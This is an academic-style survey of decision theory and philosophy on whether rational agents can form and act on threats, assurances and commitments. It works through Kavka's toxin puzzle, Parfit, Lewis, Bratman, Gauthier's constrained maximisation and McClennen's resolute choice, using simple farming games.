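The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger, guilt and similar emotions act as commitment devices. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could recover it by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith expects Jones to care only about money, he can take the briefcase safely. If he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court regardless, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps both the briefcase and his earnings. Guilt can make assurances credible in the same way. A neighbour can safely help a farmer who would feel terrible about not returning the help.

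An emotion of this kind is useful only if other people can detect it and it is hard to fake. Frank points to involuntary signs such as blushing and changes in facial expression. His argument doesn't require these signs to be perfectly reliable, and Gauthier makes a similar assumption about people's dispositions in his defence of cooperation.

Frank tested part of this claim with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour and then went to separate rooms. Each person played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81 per cent of the time, and predictions of defection about 57 per cent of the time. Random predictions of defection would have been right only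 26 per cent of the time.

So they could predict each other's choices to some extent, but these figures imply that they missed about six in ten defections. Their predictions might not have changed what they should do, because even a partner they expected to defect cooperated about 43 per cent of the time, and in the harvest game it is worth helping anyone whose chance of returning the help is above one third. The experiment tested only whether people can recognise cooperators, and recognising who would carry out a threat may be easier or harder.

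### When a visible temper pays

Anger might help the people who have it and still be uncommon. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). In their approach, people act on their own preferences, and preferences that produce higher material payoffs spread more through the population. A preference for revenge can therefore spread if it brings more material gain than loss.

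The two farming games show how much this depends on how visible the second mover's motives are. Suppose the payoffs are material and some second movers also have a feeling that the table leaves out. In the lane game, an angry type always refuses if her neighbour stops. In the harvest game, a conscientious type always returns help. The first mover detects the second mover's type with probability t, and otherwise knows only how common each type is. He risks stopping or helping only when the odds favour it, and the threshold is where the special type makes up one third of the population.

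| Game | Share of special type | Special type earns | Ordinary type earns | Special type does better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Below one third | 3t | 2 | t is above 2/3 |
| Lane | Above one third | 3 | 3 − t | t is above 0 |
| Harvest | Below one third | 2t | 0 | t is above 0 |
| Harvest | Above one third | 2 | 3 − 3t | t is above 1/3 |

When angry farmers are rare, a neighbour who can't tell what a farmer is like stops sharing the upkeep, and an angry farmer then gets 0. She does better than an ordinary farmer only if her neighbour recognises her more than two thirds of the time. A bad temper is therefore hard to establish, though it is easy to keep once established. Conscience spreads more easily at first, because any chance of being recognised is better than never getting help. It is harder to make universal, because once it is common, ordinary farmers can profit by passing as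 conscientious unless neighbours detect types more than a third of the time.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reach more general conclusions in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which studies people paired at random to play a game. If players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, so cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can't last. Even a very small chance of seeing preferences can sometimes destabilize an inefficient equilibrium.

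### Other preferences, or no second decision?

A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insult. If so, she chooses freely at the point of action and does what she likes best, and the only mistake was to assume that she cared about nothing but money. Or she may have a rule against accepting insulting offers and not reconsider it when an offer arrives. She then violates forward-looking evaluation or, if she can't depart from the rule, openness.

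The people dealing with her don't need to know which explanation is right. A neighbour in the lane game cares only about how likely she is to refuse. Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbents have different preferences from ordinary ones, while those in Milgrom and Roberts's model follow rules. In both models, ordinary incumbents fight to build a reputation.

But the difference affects whether her refusal is rational according to CDT. The payoffs in the original lane game already include such feelings, so if anger makes the second mover prefer refusing to maintaining the lane, she is playing a different game, in which the threat is credible. An ultimatum experiment fixes the money but not the utilities, so a refusal there doesn't show that anyone would refuse in the lane game as described.

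Some evidence favours the explanation based on preferences. Responders refuse less often when more money is at stake, as we would expect if they weigh their anger against the money they would lose, though a rule could also include an exception for large sums. Grimm and Mengel's result is hard to reconcile with a firm rule, since a ten-minute delay shouldn't weaken one. The result fits an emotion that fades, or a person who decides again once she has calmed down.

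One could try to separate the explanations by comparing responders who announced that they would refuse low offers with responders who said nothing. If only the first group refused, that would suggest that their earlier decision caused the refusals. But announcing the threat may also have made them want to keep their word, and economists could count that as a preference too.

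## Can a rational agent intend to do what it would be irrational to do?

Suppose that the second mover in the lane game has no temper or penalty to bind her, but that her neighbour can tell what she sincerely intends. If she intended to refuse, he would go on sharing the upkeep and she would get 3 instead of 2. Forming the intention would therefore benefit her, although carrying it out would not. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1991) separates the question of whether she can rationally form the intention from the question of whether, having formed it, she can rationally act on it if her neighbour stops sharing anyway.

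### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Much of the discussion began with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to respond with a sanction that would harm innocent people.
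- This intention would very likely deter the offence.
- The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence, or less.
- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Kavka's example is a superpower that expects its rival to learn of any bluff through leaks or espionage. He grants that bluffing is usually a promising option, so few real situations meet the first condition.

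Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people, that retaliation would kill another 100 million, and that the intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the intention, the expected number of deaths is 50 million. With it, the number is 2 million, even if the superpower is certain to retaliate, so the intention looks right. But after an attack, retaliating would kill 100 million more people and save nobody.

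Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moral philosophers have assumed instead that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows is wrong. That assumption is reasonable when an intention matters only because of the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the defender never performs the act.

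His second paradox is that a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention. If he doesn't treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, he isn't good, and if he does but is disposed to retaliate anyway, he isn't rational. He can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka regards this as only trying to form the intention, which a vengeful person could succeed in forming.

That leads to a third paradox, in which the good defender ought to corrupt himself by starting some process, such as a re-education programme, that might make him willing to retaliate. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrols at a good college in the hope that the other students' habits will rub off. Schelling's negotiators delegated decisions to other people, whereas Kavka's defender delegates the decision to his own later self after changing what that self will want.

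Kavka argues that self-corruption can be worth attempting even if bluffing is more likely to work, because the defender can try both, and when the disaster is great enough, even a small chance of acquiring the intention is worth having. He adds that a defender who is already vengeful would be wrong to reform.

### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) offers a simpler case, with no victims and an unconditional intention. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind once you are paid.

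Suppose the day of illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. The outcome is worth nothing to you if you don't form the intention, $990,000 if you form it and drink, and $1,000,000 if you form it and don't drink. These outcomes are in the same order as the second mover's in the harvest game. The scanner takes the place of a neighbour who is a good judge of sincerity.

Kavka's reasoning can be set out so that it shows where the free choice assumption enters:

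1. Whatever you intend at midnight, you will be able to leave the toxin alone tomorrow afternoon. (This is openness.)
2. By then the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that. If only what follows from an act counts, drinking costs you the equivalent of $10,000 and gains you nothing. (This is forward-looking evaluation.)
3. You will be rational tomorrow afternoon, so you won't drink.
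4. You know all of this tonight.
5. You can't intend to do something if you know that you will have good reason not to do it, and no reason to do it.
6. So you can't intend to drink the toxin, and you won't get the money.

If you plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink. Evidential decision theory doesn't help either, because by the afternoon you will have seen your bank balance, and drinking will no longer be evidence about it. Kavka also considers whether you could convince yourself tonight that only people who drink get paid. He rules this out by supposing that a private investigator finds either that nobody has received the offer before or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

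Each of the obvious ways to win the money makes one of the steps false. You could sign a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, which would give you a reason to drink (step 2). A hypnotist could interfere with your rationality (step 3), or you could arrange to forget the relevant facts (step 4). The billionaire's terms forbid all of these.

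Step 5 is harder to assess. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* observes that all the available explanations appeal to the close link between intention and action, but in different ways. In Kavka's explanation, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, so you can't have one just because having it would be useful. He compares intentions to beliefs, which depend on evidence in a similar way. If somebody offered you a million dollars to believe that seven is even, the money would be just as hard to collect.

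Levy (2009) points out in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that even if forming an intention is rational, it doesn't follow that forming it is possible, and the puzzle itself may be a counterexample. Mele argues in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that the puzzle raises difficult questions about what intending is, whether or not the intention is rational, so it may not be mainly about rationality. Gauthier rejects step 3 and thinks that a rational person would drink the toxin, a view that needs its own discussion.

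### Rational irrationality

A causal decision theorist can accept Kavka's argument and still recommend acquiring the intention when there is a way to do so. Like any other act, taking a pill or hiring a hypnotist to produce the intention is rational if its expected consequences are the best available, and whether the action it later leads to is rational is a separate question.

Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* illustrates this with an example he calls "Schelling's Case". A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat, but even if the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He is now visibly unmoved by threats and in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason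 to kill anyone.

While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so this behaviour isn't needed to convince the robber. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts has only bad effects and is irrational.

The man can't act rationally throughout. If he leaves the drug in the cupboard, he fails to do what would best protect his family, and if he takes it, he will act irrationally afterwards. Parfit accepts this consequence and holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even when the acts that come from it are irrational.

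Someone might object that the drugged man's acts aren't irrational, because he can't help what he does. Parfit replies to a similar objection by saying that a person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but her own desires or dispositions stopped her. This is a strong form of openness, and it is less convincing for a man whom a drug has driven mad than for someone with a stubborn character. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) says that if an irrevocable disposition forces an agent to act against her preferences, the act is irrational, or perhaps non-rational because she isn't really in control. Either way, the disposition causes the act without giving her a reason for it.

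This answer works well for the robber case, where there is a drug. It doesn't explain how anyone could form the intention without one, but its defenders don't need it to. They can say that a rational person offered the billionaire's deal doesn't get the million, just as a rational person in Newcomb's problem usually finds the opaque box empty. Missing out on the million is easier to accept in the billionaire's case than in Newcomb's problem, because no act available to the person would have got her the money.

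### Lewis on nuclear deterrence

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sides with Kavka and gives the same answer for deterrence. He sees no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate and condemning the retaliation, because they are separate acts performed on different days. He calls it a "sad thing" that doing what you should today might cause you to do what you shouldn't tomorrow.

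The people involved are harder to judge. If the paradox applies to real missile crews, they have protected their country in the best way possible and are also ready to massacre millions for nothing. Lewis thinks we should say both things about them and not look for an overall verdict, which only a last judgment would require.

But Lewis doesn't believe the paradox applies to American nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, the president wouldn't know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. So he could never be sure that vengeance was the only reason left to counterattack. Lewis argues that an intention to counterattack only if it seemed right at the time would be frightening enough to deter anybody.

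A rational agent can form that intention without a drug, because she expects to have a reason for whatever she does. The lane game would work in the same way if the payoffs were uncertain. Suppose both farmers knew there was a 40 per cent chance that the second mover would no longer need the lane by autumn. She could sincerely intend to maintain it if she still needed it and not otherwise. Her neighbour would then expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from stopping and 2 from carrying on, so he would carry on. A farmer whose neighbour knows that she will need the lane can't deter him in this way.

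Lewis admits that his account of what American officers intend is partly a hope. It also has to explain the "massive attack options" in the US war plan. He regards these as plans meant to give leaders options and scare the enemy, and says we shouldn't infer intentions from them. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, thinks that real governments did have the paradoxical policy, though perhaps not consistently, or only as a last resort. He also disagrees with Kavka, arguing that a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational.

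### Bratman on stable plans

People often keep to their intentions without taking drugs or signing contracts. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, argues that they need to settle some matters in advance because they have too little time and attention to start every decision from scratch, and because they must be able to predict their own actions to organise their lives and cooperate with others. Someone who reconsidered every decision at every moment would get little use from making plans.

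A planner can still have good reason to drop a plan, and Bratman proposes a "no-regret condition" to help tell when. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give it in two parts: if you stuck with the plan, you would be glad in the end, and if you didn't, you would regret it. Suppose a woman plans to have only one drink at a party because she has to work early. At ten o'clock she would rather have a second drink than a clear head, but she knows tomorrow she would be glad to have refused it and sorry to have accepted. Her plan meets the condition, so it can be rational for her to follow it despite what she wants at ten o'clock.

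The plan to drink the toxin doesn't meet this condition. If you drink, you will spend a day in pain knowing that you could have kept the million without drinking, and if you don't, you will have nothing to regret. Bratman thinks you shouldn't drink. A plan to return the help in the harvest game, or to refuse in the lane game, fails for the same reason, because the second mover would be better off dropping it.

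The condition relaxes forward-looking evaluation slightly by allowing attitudes the agent expects to have later to outweigh her present ranking. But it gives no weight to benefits she has already received and would have kept anyway. According to Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Bratman first emphasised the practical need for stability and later grounded the condition in a broader theory of what it takes to be a full-blown agent.

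MacIntosh considers, for the nuclear case, whether you could form the intention by resolving never to think about the matter again. He says the defender has every reason to reflect after an attack, because reflection would prevent pointless harm. If she has deadened herself to such reasons, she acts in what he calls "a non-rational daze". So although Bratman's theory explains how people form ordinary intentions, it implies that someone who understands the billionaire's offer can't rationally form the intention it rewards.

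### Changing what one prefers

To solve the problem, MacIntosh questions an assumption that the other answers share, that the agent's preferences stay the same. He argues that an act is rational if it expresses preferences that are rational to have. An agent's present preferences are not rational to have if having different ones would satisfy the present ones better.

Suppose the second mover in the lane game came to value refusing for its own sake, so that refusing was worth 2.5 to her instead of 0. If her neighbour recognised the change, he would go on sharing the upkeep, and she would get 3. By her original preferences, this is better than the 2 she would otherwise get, so by those preferences she should adopt the new ones. If he stopped anyway, she would refuse, because 2.5 is more than the 2 she would get by maintaining the lane.

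She also has no reason to change back, because her new preferences are the only ones she has, and by them maintaining the lane would be a loss. Changing her preferences therefore has an advantage over merely adopting a disposition to refuse while still preferring a usable lane. MacIntosh argues that once the other player has acted, such a disposition can do no more good, and the reasoning that supported adopting it now supports dropping it.

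MacIntosh's proposal keeps the free choice assumption intact. The farmer can still do either act, and she chooses the one whose consequences she now values more. Her new preference works like the penalty described earlier, except that nobody else holds it, so nobody can agree to cancel it. But refusing now gets her something she wants, so she no longer intends to do what would be irrational.

The difficulty is how she acquires the preference. If she could acquire it just by seeing that it would benefit her, she could form the intention without a drug or a device. In the toxin case, you would come to value drinking at more than $10,000, enough to outweigh the illness, and you would gladly drink tomorrow. Kavka mentions people who could already win in a similar way because they take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. But most people can no more start wanting to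 be ill than they can start intending it, and a reason to have a desire isn't the same as a reason to want the thing itself.

Lewis raises a further problem in a footnote. He grants that implanting an intention would require implanting a desire to fulfil it, so fulfilling the intention would satisfy that desire. But if the desire didn't fit with your others, acting on it would be only minimally rational, because it wouldn't serve your desires as a whole. This would be true of a defender who hates killing but has added a single wish to retaliate. To avoid the problem, she would have to change much more of what she cares about, which is close to the self-corruption that Kavka described. Kavka's student may manage something like that over a few years at college, but the billionaire requires the intention by midnight.

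## Can a plan or disposition make a costly act rational?

Gauthier thinks that the second mover in the harvest game can have good reason to return the help, even though she would still prefer to keep the day to herself and nothing penalises her for doing so. He accepts openness but rejects forward-looking evaluation, because on his view her reason comes from the disposition or commitment that got her the help. He argued for versions of this view from 1975 onwards and revised it several times, largely because of what it implied about threats.

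### Constrained maximisation

The best-known version appears in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts, Gauthier starts from the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Gauthier calls people who reason this way straightforward maximisers, because they always choose the act with the highest expected utility for themselves. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as the result is reasonably fair and leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

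A constrained maximiser differs from a straightforward maximiser with foresight. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that both may cooperate in the early rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only a constrained maximiser will cooperate in the last round, if she expects her partner to be constrained too. Her disposition benefits her through the opportunities it brings, but when she acts on it she gives up what she could have gained by defecting.

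Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2/3 each. A straightforward maximiser gets 1/3 whoever he meets, because nobody will cooperate with him. So a constrained maximiser never does worse than a straightforward one, and he does better whenever he meets another constrained maximiser.

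### How well must people recognise each other?

The most advantageous disposition for people would be to look trustworthy and defect whenever defecting would benefit them. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on people being at least translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance. He works out how reliable this detection has to be.

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and he exploits her. Everyone starts from the 1/3 that mutual defection brings. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when she cooperates with another, which happens with probability rp, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser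 gains 2/3 when he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser has the higher expected utility only when p is more than three times q. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, a constrained maximiser expects about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. If q rises to 0.25, the figures become about 0.39 and 0.42, so the straightforward maximiser does better. When only one person in ten is constrained, p must be more than 11 times q, and even when almost everybody is, p must be more than twice q.

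Strangers would find this difficult. In the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people who had talked for half an hour still missed about six in ten defections. If q is 0.6, p/q can't exceed 1.7 even if cooperators always recognise each other, so with these payoffs constraint would not have been advantageous. Neighbours who have known each other for years may be better at spotting defectors.

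The calculation leaves out cases in which one constrained maximiser defects against another by mistake, which Franssen (1994) adds in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the payoffs above, these cases don't weaken Gauthier's argument, because one of the pair then gets 1 and the other 0, which is more in total than 1/3 each. Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument works only for a single rational person who joins a population of people who simply follow rules. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, that person can't treat r as given.

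Jordan Howard Sobel raises the same difficulty in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed, which amounts to applying independence to dispositions. Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on the one that person chooses.

He also denies that constraint is always beneficial when dispositions are fully visible. In his three-person prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column are constrained maximisers and Level is not. Row and Column would get 2 each if all three defected, but 3 each if they cooperate while Level defects, so they cooperate even though they know Level's disposition. Level does better by defecting whatever the others do, and he would gain nothing by becoming constrained. Gauthier's argument is more secure for two people, because a cooperator can then exclude a defector without losing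 anything.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if constraint benefits the agent, a defender of forward-looking evaluation can say, as Parfit does, that it is rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Gauthier holds instead that if a rational person's dispositions are rational, so are the choices that come from them. Darwall (1986) calls this the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*.

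Darwall thinks that Parfit and Gauthier disagree about where a theory of rationality should begin. Parfit begins with an aim, such as that one's life go as well as possible, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so he has no reason to expect the verdicts to match. A utilitarian can similarly say that the best character to have may sometimes lead a person to act wrongly. Gauthier begins with an ideal of the rational person and works out from it which acts are rational, much as Kant began with the good will. But Gauthier also uses the person's aim to decide which dispositions are rational, and Darwall thinks this threatens to undermine Gauthier's case against Parfit. If the aim can be used to judge dispositions, it is hard to see why it can't be used to judge acts too.

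Gauthier's original argument started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. He argued that people do better if they believe his own theory instead, so by the standard theory they should come to believe it. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it.

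Gauthier later argued for his theory directly from the benefits of accepting it. Parfit replies that the benefits of holding a belief are not evidence that it is true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that only someone called Bertie, in a pink bow tie, can act rationally. Gauthier accepts that such a demon could make it worthwhile to hold false beliefs about rationality.

In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) replies to Kagan's objection. The standard theory and constrained maximisation give the same advice when only the agent's own behaviour varies. If choosing a disposition is such a choice, the standard theory can be right about it even though constrained maximisation is right overall. This reply requires other people's dispositions to stay fixed while the agent chooses hers, which Franssen and Sobel question. Dean also concedes that a defender of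 Gauthier still has to explain why it counts against a theory if its followers do worse.

### Carrying out a failed threat

Gauthier had already applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence in a 1984 article. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013) sums up the theory in two rules. It is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility, and rational to carry it out if it was rational to form it.

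If a sincere threat in the lane game has a 90 per cent chance of working, it is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 to the second mover, who gets 2 if she doesn't threaten. So she should form the intention to refuse. If her neighbour stops anyway, she should carry it out, although she will get 0 and could have had 2. She may back down only if she discovers that she had misjudged the odds.

Lewis accepted that the intention to retaliate could be rational but denied that this made retaliation rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently approve of a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. Parfit answered that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention. On his view, retaliation after a failed threat is an unwelcome side effect of the policy, and someone can think the policy worth that risk without thinking the retaliation rational.

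Parfit also describes a case in which two men on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. The first has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and hopes to make the second his slave. The second protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores all threats. In a careless moment, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's early view implies that the second should keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition. Gauthier accepted this implication in *Morals by Agreement*.

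He later weakened the principle, and Parfit proposed a further revision. The three versions differ in what a person must reasonably believe for acting on a disposition to be rational.

| What the person must reasonably believe | Keeping the coconut | Keeping it if the disposition once saved his life | Returning the help in the harvest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| When he acquired the disposition, that it would make his life go better | Rational | Rational | Rational |
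| Now, that acquiring it has made his life go better overall | Not rational | Rational | Rational |
| Now, that still having it makes his life go better | Not rational | Not rational | Not rational |

Gauthier moved from the version in the top row to the one in the middle row. Parfit then changed the story so that the threat-ignorer's disposition did make his life go better, because without it he would have obeyed an earlier order that would have killed him. Rescuers have also just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The middle version still implies that he should let himself be blown up. The bottom version avoids this, but it also removes the reason to keep promises. In the harvest game, being trustworthy helps the second mover while her neighbour is deciding whether to help, but once he has helped, it only makes her lose a day's work.

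Gauthier points out that making an exception for disastrous threats when the man acquired the disposition could have made it less valuable in advance, presumably because an enemy would then threaten disaster every time. Parfit adds that anyone who allows exceptions here must also allow them for trustworthiness, which is what Gauthier most wants to defend.

### Assurances without threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence. Under his new test, an act is rational if it fits the agent's earlier commitments and leaves her better off than if she had never made them, even if some other act would now be better still. The relevant payoffs in the two farming games are these.

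| The second mover's payoff | Harvest game | Lane game |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her word | 2 | 0 |
| She breaks it when the time comes | 3 | 2 |
| She never gave it | 0 | 2 |

A causal decision theorist compares keeping her word with breaking it, and breaks it in both games. By Gauthier's test, the farmer compares keeping her word with never having given it. She returns the help, because that gets her 2 and never having given the assurance would have got her 0. She maintains the lane despite her threat, because refusing would get her 0 and never having made the threat would have got her 2. She can foresee this, so she can give a sincere assurance but can't make a sincere threat.

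She would do better still if she gave the assurance sincerely and then kept her day to herself. Gauthier agrees that she could do each of these things, but she can't choose them together, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to honour it.

He justifies treating the two games differently by what the agent learns in each. A farmer whose threat has failed learns that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked, while a farmer whose neighbour has helped her learns that her assurance had the effect she wanted.

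The same test implies that a person should drink Kavka's toxin, since she ends up ill but much richer than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier asks sceptics to imagine that somebody could strap them to a couch before midnight, with a tube in the mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, most people would think the million dollars well worth the ordeal. Simply deciding to drink would earn the same money without the night on the couch. But someone who has only decided, unlike someone strapped down, still has to choose whether to drink in the morning, and Kavka thinks she can't rationally choose to do it.

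MacIntosh doubts that it matters so much whether someone does better than she would have done with no commitment. A farmer who returns the help passes up an advantage, just as someone who carries out a threat does. The farmer is still better off, but MacIntosh thinks the puzzle was how a rational person could pass up an advantage at all. Someone who refuses to make a threat that is likely to work also passes up an advantage, since she gives up a very good chance of her best outcome.

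He also finds a conflict within the theory. Suppose the second mover could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to refuse. Doing so would serve her aims, so it should be rational, but it would give her an intention that the theory rules out. Parfit could accept both results, but Gauthier wanted a theory that avoided the conflict.

### Threats as part of a policy

The 1994 test also rules out some assurances. Gauthier describes a farmer who doesn't yet know how returning her neighbour's help will turn out for her. If she returns it, she has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and a 0.2 chance of ending up with 0. If he doesn't help her, she gets 5. An assurance that she honours whatever happens therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than the 5 she gets without his help.

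But if she turns out to be unlucky, honouring her promise leaves her with 0, and she would have had 5 if she had promised nothing. By Gauthier's test she should then break her word. The most she can sincerely offer is to return the help if she is lucky. Her neighbour gets 9 by staying at home, 10 if he helps and she returns it, and 0 if he helps and she doesn't. The expected value of her offer to him is only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so he stays at home and she gets 5.

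MacIntosh observes that an assurance of this kind has the same structure as a threat. In both, a person improves her prospects by making a commitment that may leave her worse off than if she had made none.

Gauthier's remedy is to consider policies as well as single commitments. He thinks it is rational for a firm to retaliate against a competitor's price cut, even if it loses money by doing so, as long as it is still better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliating. Suppose the second mover shares lanes with ten neighbours and threatens all of them. Nine keep sharing the upkeep and one stops. If she carries out the failed threat, she gets 9 × 3 + 0 = 27. Without a policy of threatening, she would have got 10 × 2 = 20. Refusing to maintain the tenth lane therefore passes the test, although she would get 2 more by maintaining it.

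With these payoffs, the policy passes whenever more than two thirds of her threats work. Under the 1984 theory, a single threat was worth making at the same odds. So by assessing policies, Gauthier recovers much of what he had given up. He still excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain, including threats of suicidal nuclear retaliation. He also suspects that threats might not be rational at all among fully rational people, because such people might respond with a policy of resisting threats.

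The appeal to policies has the odd consequence that, in the lane game, whether a farmer should refuse to maintain one lane depends on how her threats to other people have turned out, which has nothing to do with this neighbour or this lane. Parfit's man on the island is a harder case. If his policy is to ignore threats, and he would have died long ago without it, then he is better off for having had it, even if there is an explosion today. By Gauthier's test he should keep the coconut, even though rescuers are walking up the beach.

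### Why not drop the commitment afterwards?

MacIntosh argues that both the 1984 and the 1994 theories face a "reversion problem", because a useful disposition stops being useful once the other player has acted. If the rational act is the one that fits the best disposition to have, then once the second mover in the harvest game has received help, it becomes rational for her not to return it. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help her. MacIntosh says the problem arises because her desires stay the same throughout and keep giving her a reason to reconsider.

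Dean finds this kind of objection perverse. If a policy is the best one for a certain situation, he says, it can't become the wrong policy merely because that situation has arisen. This is a fair reply if the agent judges the policy as a whole, including the help it has already brought her. But MacIntosh has her re-evaluate it by what it will bring from now on, so the two again disagree about forward-looking evaluation, this time of policies.

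MacIntosh (1989) puts the point as a dilemma in *Two Gauthiers?*. If the farmer can drop her disposition after receiving the help, it doesn't bind her. If she can't drop it, it works like a compulsion implanted by a hypnotist, and she doesn't return the help voluntarily. Gauthier wants her act to be voluntary, and he would have to give up openness to accept a disposition that takes away her choice.

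If she instead changes her preferences, as MacIntosh recommends, she acts voluntarily, but nothing constrains her. Sobel rejects this solution because he thinks a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, leaving aside the effects of having the preference. For example, someone might rationally want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, even while sure that only people who don't want wealth get it.

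The philosopher Joe Mintoff answered the dilemma by arguing that constraint can be both rational and voluntary. He relied on an account of rational intention similar to ones others had been developing for separate reasons. Bratman's theory of plans suggests how such an answer might work. The farmer could reconsider once she has received help, so she acts voluntarily if she returns it. As long as it is reasonable for her not to reconsider, she can do what she intended.

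It is hard to explain why she is reasonable not to reconsider. She has plenty of time to think, and she knows that thinking would save her a day's work. Her plan also fails Bratman's own no-regret condition. A defender of constraint therefore needs a stricter rule than Bratman's about when to reconsider, and a reason to follow it beyond the fact that being someone who follows it would have been useful.

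### Resolute choice

McClennen's "resolute choice" is another way to keep to a plan without being compelled to. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best overall and lets it guide her later choices. The main rival is "sophisticated choice", in which a person predicts what she will prefer at each later point and considers only plans that she would then carry out. This is backward induction applied to oneself. A sophisticated farmer predicts that she won't return the help, so she gives no assurance and gets 0. A resolute farmer gives the assurance, receives the help, returns it, and gets 2.

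Gauthier's farmer returns the help although she would rather not. A resolute agent also returns it, but according to McClennen she never acts against her preferences among the acts available to her. Considering only the outcomes, she still ranks keeping her day to herself above returning the help. But her preference between the two acts also depends on the plan she is carrying out, and given that plan she prefers to return the help. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call her a constrained maximiser.

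This denies that a player should choose as if she had arrived in the middle of the game with no history. Subgame perfection and Selten's division of one player into separate agents both depend on that idea.

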